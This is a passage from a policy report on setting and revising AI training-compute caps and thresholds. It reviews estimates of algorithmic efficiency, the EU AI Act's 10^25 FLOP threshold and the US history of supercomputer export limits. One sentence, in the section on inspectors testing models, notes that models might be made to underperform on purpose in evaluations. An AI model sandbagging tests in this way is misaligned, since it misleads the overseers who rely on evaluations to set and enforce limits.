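If the gain *A*(*t*) depends on the size of the run as well as the date, no single factor converts FLOP into effective compute, and a review body has to measure the gain near the cap. Suppose the body relied on small experiments and found a gain of 1.57 times, while the true gain at 10²⁴ FLOP was 10 times. It would lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, when holding capability steady required 10²³. The reverse error becomes more likely as the cap falls. A factor measured on runs of 10²⁴ FLOP could be too large for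 runs of 10²², and a body that kept using it would lower the cap too far.

Scale dependence also makes historical rates a poor guide to progress under a cap. Developers were increasing the size of their training runs severalfold each year while researchers measured the gains, so some of the apparent progress came from using old ideas at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer. A treaty can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the reference methods and amount of compute.

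*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of the idea, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Once compute stops growing, capability eventually stagnates, so a fixed cap would need few cuts. But the paper also suggests that developers facing a lasting limit might learn to make much better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

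### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table gives the main estimates. The last two rows mainly measure the cost of running models, which is often reported alongside training efficiency but is a different quantity.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scale, slope from 12 Llama models | 6 | 1–50 |
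| MIRI | Least compute at fixed levels, 2023–2025 | 16–60; forecast of 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement after reviewing the field | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1 | None given |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | About 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%, one science test) |
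| Tadepalli | Weighted pool of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

The estimates differ partly because the low ones mostly cover pre-training. Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from later stages, especially training models to reason step by step. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Data that stop in 2023 don't include these gains. Ho's guess of 10 times a year is meant to include them, but there is too little public information on the compute used in later stages to measure a trend.

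Distillation raises the high estimates, because most counts leave out the compute used to train the large model that the small one learns from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute. Whether the omission is a mistake depends on the purpose of the estimate. If stronger models already exist above the cap, developers under the cap can learn from them, and a review should include that benefit. But nobody can distil a capability that no model yet has, so the rate at which developers catch up with old models may exaggerate how soon a small run could reach something new. MIRI says that its estimate of 16 to 60 times is a catch-up rate.

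Better data probably also explains a large part of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year implies a roughly millionfold gain. Ho doubts that changes in architecture could explain so much and suspects that most of it came from data. The cause is irrelevant to the cap, since a cleaner dataset loosens the limit just as a better algorithm does. But a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft would leave a major source of gains open if it covered only algorithms.

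Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test performance fell by 5 to 10 times a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the apparent agreement with the 2024 rate for training is mostly a coincidence, because the price figure concerns running models and largely reflects distillation.

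*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving the price figure half the total weight. The result, about 2.5 times a year, suits the paper's question of how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips. Using it to set a training cap would be risky. The top of its 95% range, 7.5 times a year, is below Ho's central guess.

Official assessments are not much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, takes its rate of algorithmic progress from a single study published in 2024.

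### Would a cap slow the gains?

A review body would also want to know how much the cap slows efficiency gains by limiting researchers' experiments. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating how much compute the original experiments used.

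Many of the innovations had used very little compute. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, 25,000 times less than a cap of 10²⁴. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to carry out the same calculation. Barnett also considered limits on the total compute available to a researcher. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

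The study undercounts the compute used, because it counts published experiments and leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and everything done after pre-training. But researchers who had plenty of chips had no reason to limit their use, and many could probably have managed with fewer. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level could begin to constrain research.

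Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about restrictions. They argue that limits on compute could slow progress substantially, since an innovation that works well only in large runs may look mediocre in small ones and go unnoticed. The two positions are partly compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but finding out how good it was took much larger models. However, developers under a cap well below today's frontier would keep what they had already learned and would have strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale. The safest assumption is that the old rate of progress will not hold, and that nobody knows in advance whether it will rise or fall.

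### Turning a range into a cap

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties want next year's models to be no more capable than this year's. Their experts adopt Ho's estimate that compute efficiency grows about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the gain is between 2 and 50 times. Next year's cap could then be anywhere from a half to a fiftieth of today's.

Ho's range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as 2 is a fifth of 10 and 50 is five times 10. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the choices look like this:

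| Percentile used | Assumed gain | Next year's cap (FLOP) | Chance that the cap is too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 | 5 × 10²³ | 90% |
| 25th | 4.3 | 2.3 × 10²³ | 75% |
| 50th | 10 | 1 × 10²³ | 50% |
| 75th | 23 | 4.3 × 10²² | 25% |
| 90th | 50 | 2 × 10²² | 10% |

The experts could agree on all the evidence and still propose caps that differ by a factor of 25, depending on which percentile of the estimated efficiency gain they use. If the parties set the cap using the 10th percentile, a doubling, and efficiency actually rises fiftyfold, developers get 25 times the effective compute the parties intended. Developers get one twenty-fifth of the intended amount if the parties use the 90th percentile, a fiftyfold gain, and efficiency only doubles.

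The right percentile depends on how bad each error is. Let *L* be the harm from a cap that is too loose by a given factor and *S* the harm from one that is too strict by the same factor. If harm grows in proportion to the size of the error on the logarithmic scale, the percentile *L*/(*L* + *S*) minimizes expected harm. Someone who thinks the errors are equally bad should therefore choose the 50th percentile, while someone who thinks looseness is nine times worse should choose the 90th.

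*L* and *S* depend on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, how much one values the medicines and software that a stricter cap would delay, and who bears the loss, so no experiment on language models can determine them. A government with a large AI industry will probably give *S* more weight than one without. Weighing *L* against *S* is a political choice, and a body that reports only one "best estimate" makes that choice without saying so when it picks the middle.

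The parties could set the percentile in the treaty and leave only the evidence to the experts. That would help, but the cap would still depend heavily on which evidence the experts chose. With MIRI's forecast instead of Ho's, the 50th percentile gives a cap of 5 × 10²² FLOP and the 90th gives 5 × 10²¹. The latter is below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would start under MIRI's own draft.

The drafters of a fixed schedule face the same uncertainty over a longer period. If the rate is constant but unknown, a range of 2 to 50 times a year becomes 32 to about 300 million times over five years. No percentile of that distribution is a sensible basis for a timetable, which is a good reason to include some means of correction even in a fixed schedule.

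### Evidence that a treaty could create

Much of the uncertainty exists because outsiders have only fragmentary evidence. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence, and Tadepalli calls for better data on efficiency in frontier models. An agreement with inspectors could provide both.

Inspectors could start by training a set of reference models with the best methods they know when the agreement begins. Five models, each with about three times the compute of the last, would cover the range from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they would need about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost around $1.5 million if a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million. Staff and tuning would add to that, but the sum is small for a treaty organisation. Inspectors could then measure directly how capability rises with compute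 near the cap, which Ho and colleagues had to infer from a dozen Llama models.

Each year the inspectors would train a second set of models with newer methods and data. If a new model trained with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP matched the old 10²⁴ model, efficiency at the cap would have risen fourfold. The inspectors could also train models with new methods on old data and old methods on new data, as Patel and Han did, to learn where the gain came from and whether it was likely to continue.

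Inspectors won't know every developer's private methods, so the body would also have to test their models, as MIRI's draft allows. It would already have the exact FLOP of every monitored run, so it could identify developers whose models did much better than the reference set at the same compute, and see the spread between developers as well as the average. The tests would need unpublished questions, separate scores for the most dangerous skills, and a fixed amount of compute per answer, so that a model couldn't appear efficient to train merely because it used more compute to answer. Developers might still make their models underperform on purpose, a problem that belongs with the discussion of control of the review body.

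Better measurement would narrow the range considerably but not eliminate it. Inspectors can't measure a method that a developer has discovered but not yet used. They can also measure only past gains, while the cap has to hold until the next review. If efficiency rose fourfold last year, the body must still decide whether to allow for another fourfold rise, at a time when a new architecture might arrive.

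## The EU AI Act threshold and the Commission's power to amend it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as technology changes, without passing a new law. Since June 2026 it has had a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. The figure is a trigger threshold, so training above it remains lawful, but the procedure for amending it is the closest working equivalent of the expert review that the draft treaties only outline. The threshold dates from 2023 and was unchanged in late 2026.

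### A presumption and a duty to update it

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model falls in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. A provider may still argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

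The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers factors such as the model's size, the data and the number of registered users. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the threshold, but Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation.

Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. But it sets no date or interval, so the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary.

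The wording also does not settle whether the threshold should fall as algorithms improve or rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since the end of 2023, a threshold tracking the same capability would now be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold that had risen with frontier training compute, by a factor of four to five each year, would now be between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Commission could defend either threshold under the same article, although the second is at least 1,700 times the first.

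### From evidence to a new number

The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that EU legislators empower it to adopt for details that may need updating. The European Commission's text of *Article 97* gives the steps:

1. The Commission consults experts designated by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
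3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

An amendment therefore takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so one government can't block a change by itself. Under MIRI's draft agreement, either the United States or China could block a change alone. Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time, but amendments already in force would stand.

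Article 97 has no urgent procedure like the Director-General's emergency revision in MIRI's draft. The Commission can only ask both institutions to waive the rest of the waiting period.

The Act also sets no time limit for gathering evidence, drafting the change and consulting national experts. If these steps took two months, which would be quick, a new threshold would realistically take at least about five months. The table shows how far efficiency would rise in the meantime. The first column assumes that Parliament and the Council both consent within a month, which would take unusual political agreement.

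| | Early consent | Normal period | Extended period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (assumed) | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Objection period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Efficiency gain at 3 times a year | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Efficiency gain at 10 times a year | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The Commission can move faster where it needs no delegated act. In 2025 it had to decide how much training compute suggests that a model is general-purpose. Its working paper proposed 10²² FLOP, and the final guidelines, published on 18 July after a public consultation, raised the figure to 10²³. The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025) and noted that the guidelines would probably keep changing. But guidelines only set out how the Commission interprets the law and can't amend the 10²⁵ threshold.

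### The Scientific Panel can advise but not decide

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the Scientific Panel. Members serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply. Their nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission's November 2026 list has eleven members from other countries, including two Americans and one Chinese national.

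During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but former employees of AI providers can serve. Members must declare any interests that might compromise their independence, including those of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

The Panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, which lets a majority of its members warn the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic risk.

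Alerts concern individual models, though, and the Panel can only advise on the threshold itself. It cannot vote on a delegated act or formally propose one. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult the member states' experts, but not the Panel.

The Panel also depends on the Commission for information and staff. A request for company data, for example to study training efficiency, needs the support of a third of the Panel's members, and the AI Office can still refuse it to protect trade secrets. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, provide the secretariat. The Commission chooses the members and appoints the chair on their recommendation. It pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

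Setting up the Panel took more than a year. The Commission adopted the rules in March 2025 and opened applications that June, in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The news service MLex had reported in the summer of 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the Panel's alerts from that August, a year before its own enforcement powers began. But the Panel was not in place for the first ten months of that one-year period.

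### Three years at 10²⁵

Doubts about the threshold surfaced before the duties attached to it took effect. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported that better efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably crossed it, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Regnier said that the threshold should change over time, but the first development is a reason to raise it and the second is a reason to lower it.

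Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now sits on the Panel, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. A lobbying paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepted compute as an imperfect measure for the time being but called for an alternative based on capabilities. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

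An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

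EU legislators then amended other parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold in Article 51 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described recent meetings of the Act's advisory bodies and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but no move to change the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold in early December, it would normally take effect no sooner than March 2027.

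### The Joint Research Centre's experts wanted it raised

The Joint Research Centre commissioned outside experts to study the question. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP immediately. The Centre published the study with a note that the study does not represent the Commission's position.

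Erben and colleagues think the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close study, and that tracking a fixed level of capability is too difficult. They accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but would lower it only as a last resort. Unless the law exempted models developed before a certain date, a lower threshold would bring many older models under the strictest duties, and the regulator would not have the staff to assess them all.

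They recommend reviews twice a year, which would consider how many models the threshold covers, how capable recent models are and how much efficiency has improved. Since a delegated act takes about five months, one amendment would barely be in force before the next review began. They also recommend publishing non-binding forecasts of the threshold, because developers need to plan training runs, which typically take two to six months. Unexpected breakthroughs might justify emergency changes, which Article 97 doesn't currently allow.

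An automatic rule could avoid some of this work. Erben and colleagues consider Heim and Koessler's example, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. With GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, that rule would now give about 10²⁶, the number they recommended. They still prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because the rule doesn't account for better algorithms and leading companies could influence it through what they disclose. But they concede that companies could also manipulate a review by choosing when to reveal their results.

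The number of models that now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP is unclear. Epoch AI had listed 33 by around mid-2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens more to cross the threshold within months. Erben and colleagues' lowest forecast for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 was 25 models, but they also mention aggressive projections of hundreds by 2026. The count also depends on definitions. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 was built from V3, whereas a regulator might count both. The official figures also depend on what companies declare, and an open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

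Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would help only briefly. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover, although Epoch AI's conservative scenario has only 10.

### Why the number hasn't moved

One explanation is that discretionary review is slow. The formal procedure accounts for only a few months of the delay. The rest came before the procedure could start, because the Commission had not decided that a change was necessary, even though France, Germany and the Joint Research Centre's experts all favoured an increase.

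A more favourable explanation is that the Commission can wait because it can designate models individually. For example, it can apply the strictest duties to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without lowering the threshold for everyone.

But designation can substitute only for lowering the threshold, and most of the pressure was to raise it. Designation cannot exempt a harmless model above the threshold. The model's provider can try to rebut the presumption, but success is meant to be exceptional under the law, and every case takes up staff time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list, not counting newer models or any below the threshold.

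Slow review therefore explains more of the delay than designation does. The Commission also had less reason to hurry before August 2026 because it could not yet enforce the duties. If it lets another year pass without proposing a new threshold or explaining why 10²⁵ is still right, the case against open-ended discretion will be much stronger.

### What carries over to a cap

The rule that silence means consent would be useful in a treaty. A review body's proposed cut could take effect after three months unless a majority of governments objected. The United States and China might each insist on a veto, but even then, one of them would have to object openly and on time to block a cut. The treaty should replace the Act's phrase "when necessary" with a date for each review and a stated target for effective compute. Otherwise, the parties could argue for years over whether to raise or lower the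 cap.

Designation is much less useful under a cap. The Commission can designate a model after studying what it can do, but a cap is meant to stop developers from training such models. The closest equivalent is the power in MIRI's draft to pause or refuse individual training runs, which inspectors would have to use before they knew what the model could do.

Some objections to lowering the EU threshold do not apply to a cap on new training. Lowering such a cap would not impose duties on older models or give the regulator more models to evaluate, but it would require inspectors to watch for smaller training runs.

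Delay in updating the number is also far more dangerous with a cap than with the EU threshold. While the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP and training runs grow, the strictest duties apply to more models every year. Some efficient models fall below the line, but the largest ones remain covered. An unchanged cap only gets looser as training becomes more efficient. Companies that find the EU threshold too low have a reason to press for a change, but developers working under a cap would probably resist one, because they would gain from every month in which the review body failed to lower it.

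## American compute thresholds, from supercomputer exports to AI training

Seven times between 1993 and 2002, American presidents raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, increasing it nearly a thousandfold in total. For part of that period officials reviewed the limit every six months, whereas the European Commission has left its AI threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP since 2023. American thresholds for AI training are much newer, and two federal ones were gone by mid-2025 without having been revised.

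### A threshold that followed the hardware

The export controls were meant to slow weapons programmes in countries such as Russia and China, which could use fast computers to design warheads or submarines. Officials rated each machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit was a trigger threshold, because companies could still export faster machines with a licence from the Commerce Department. The department approved 15 of the 16 applications it received in 2001 for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

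| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 1,500, up from 195 | The administration proposed 2,000 after industry lobbying; Japan accepted 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians | Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Administration review of widely sold machines |
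| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Six-month review by federal agencies |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Presidential decision citing rapid technical change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Defense Department estimate of what buyers could build from smaller machines |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Request from a computer industry coalition |

The 1993 figures are for the legal definition of a supercomputer, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put into force in February 1994. The later figures applied to about 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, India, Israel and Russia. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) and its archived *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006* record the change to 28,000 MTOPS. A rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) put the last increase into force.

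HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that, after six weeks of meetings, the administration proposed exactly the export thresholds that computer industry lobbyists had requested. When the chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the subject at a lunch, President Clinton sent aides a note telling them to be bolder. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), Japan, which ran the supercomputer controls jointly with the United States, protested and agreed to raise the threshold only to 1,500 MTOPS.

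The 1995 increase relied on outside experts. The Stanford study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind either conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military users, well below the level the study called uncontrollable.

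In 1999, the White House promised to re-examine the levels every six months (*Export Controls on Computers*, 1999), and in 2000 it announced the results of the first review (*Statement by the President*, 2000). Two more increases followed at intervals of about six months. In January 2001, officials told reporters that "relatively unskilled individuals" could reach 85,000 MTOPS by networking uncontrolled computers, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project.

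### Notice to Congress, without a vote

Congress had meanwhile tried to slow the process. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), it added new rules to the defence authorization act for 1998 after reports that Russia and China had evaded the controls, and Clinton signed the act despite two earlier veto threats. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to any of the listed countries, and they needed a licence if one of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days.

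The President could raise the notification level but first had to send Congress a report and wait. Under the act, which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reprints, the report must cover three matters:

- how far other countries already supply computers between the old level and the new one;
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level;
- the effect of those uses on American national security.

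The waiting period was six months at first. In 1999 the White House complained that this was too slow for the technology and asked for one month, and in October 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days. A new notification level took effect after the wait unless Congress passed a law to stop it. The President could raise the licence threshold without waiting. In January 2001 the licence threshold rose to 85,000 MTOPS immediately, and the notification level followed on 20 March.

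Notification did catch some sales. Exporters submitted 3,764 completed notifications between February 1998 and September 2000, and the Commerce Department asked for a licence application in 204 of those cases, according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Westin's (2001) testimony to a Senate committee for GAO. Exporters failed to get a licence in 165 of the 204 cases. The department formally denied 12 applications and returned the other 153 for various reasons, including missing information. Raising the notification and licence thresholds to the same level in 2001 removed this early warning for machines below the licence threshold.

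GAO repeatedly criticized the President's reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) said the first report had discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead of giving the national security assessment the law required. In 2001 Westin testified that the latest report covered only selected military uses. The report didn't mention that an 85,000 MTOPS machine could run all but four of the 194 military applications identified in the government's own study.

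GAO also suggested that Congress require full compliance with the act before any further change to the threshold, but later closed the suggestion as not implemented. Under the act, a report started the waiting period even if it left out a required finding. A treaty could avoid this weakness by delaying a change until an independent auditor confirmed that the review body had answered every question.

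### Adaptation or industry pressure?

Some increase in the thresholds was unavoidable. Ordinary desktop computers sold in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the 1996 levels had still been in force, exporters would have needed a licence to sell an office computer to a Chinese military buyer, and for many civilian sales as well. GAO agreed in 1999 that processors were getting faster and that companies sold them widely.

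Linking computers into clusters was also a growing way around controls on single machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) noted that people had linked readily available computers to reach up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at that time. So GAO objected that the thresholds were ineffective, not only that they were too high.

Comparing each threshold with the machine it matched helps to roughly separate technical progress from looser policy. The civilian threshold of July 1999 matched a machine with eight Intel Pentium processors that the industry expected to arrive a year later. The threshold of January 2002 matched a machine with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

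| | July 1999, civilian users | January 2002, all users | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors in the reference machine | 8 | 32 | 4 times |
| Approximate MTOPS per processor | 1,530 | 5,940 | 3.9 times |
| Approximate MTOPS of the machine | 12,250 | 190,000 | 15.5 times |

Faster chips accounted for about half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from assuming a bigger machine, and the increase was even larger for military users, whose 1999 threshold matched only four processors. Such bigger machines had not become common, so wider use could not justify the change in reference machine.

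In its report to Congress, the administration predicted that 32-processor Itanium machines would be widely available in early 2002, and listed ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them by May. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. A letter from the industry in August 2001 had prompted the revision, and GAO found little evidence in the department's files beyond the letter's contents.

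The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly with other agencies and an industry advisory panel. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but said the gaps didn't matter, since buyers could cluster smaller computers anyway. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. Clusters were also hard to run, because people without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

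Both explanations are therefore partly right. Officials were adapting to real technical change for most of the decade, and the 1999 figures had reasonable support. But industry strongly influenced the exact figure in 1993 and 2002, and by 2002 its forecast had largely replaced independent evidence. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 figure was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military risk.

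Improving hardware and commercial interest both pushed the export threshold up, so a review that listened mostly to industry still moved it in roughly the right direction. With a falling compute cap, technical progress would be a reason to lower the cap, but developers would have a commercial interest in keeping it high. A review body that depended on them for evidence in the same way would probably lower the cap too late.

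### Replacing MTOPS took years

By 2000, government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. The formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which matters less for scientific work. Ordinary chips had become very good at this arithmetic because video and sound use it. As a result, MTOPS could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

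The unit of measurement was harder to change than the threshold number. The 1998 act uses MTOPS, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that Congress would have to amend the law before the department could drop the unit. The Defense and Energy departments studied alternatives in 2004. In April 2005, the United States proposed a new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, and the group adopted it that December. President Bush reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule adopting the new formula took effect on 24 April. The 1998 act still refers to MTOPS.

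The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies a machine's top speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion operations per second), so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops, while a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflops without one. The weights concentrated the controls on specialised machines that few companies made.

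In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO still found that the President had not fully met the act's requirements. But the process continued after the unit changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records another increase, which followed a June 2016 report to Congress. President Trump delegated the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce in 2017.

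A FLOP cap could have the same problem. AI developers increasingly train with numbers stored in fewer bits, because chips can perform more operations per second on them. A plain count treats these operations the same as operations on longer numbers. Drafters who expect such changes should let the review body amend the counting rules as well as the cap, under the same safeguards.

### Federal AI thresholds that did not last

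President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold for AI to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

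These numbers were placeholders. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly as needed. The order set no deadline for updates and did not specify what evidence should support them. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

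A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued the AI diffusion rule, mainly to control where companies could send advanced AI chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The practical limit could therefore rise as open-weight models improved, without a new decision by officials.

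This exemption resembles what the White House wanted in 1999, when it said it hoped to replace "ad hoc judgements" with controls that accounted for how widely a product was sold. Restricting a closed model achieves little if an enemy can download a better one. But the exemption could only loosen the rule, and any company that released a powerful open model would loosen it for everyone. It also required officials to judge which of two models was more powerful. A similar formula would not work for a falling cap, because a new open model would raise the limit just as the danger increased.

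The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start two days later.

### State laws and their revision clauses

California came close to letting an agency set the compute threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model.

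The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have considered the compute used for models that seemed likely to cause serious harm, similar federal thresholds and the views of interested parties. If it failed to act in time, the original numbers would have stayed in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

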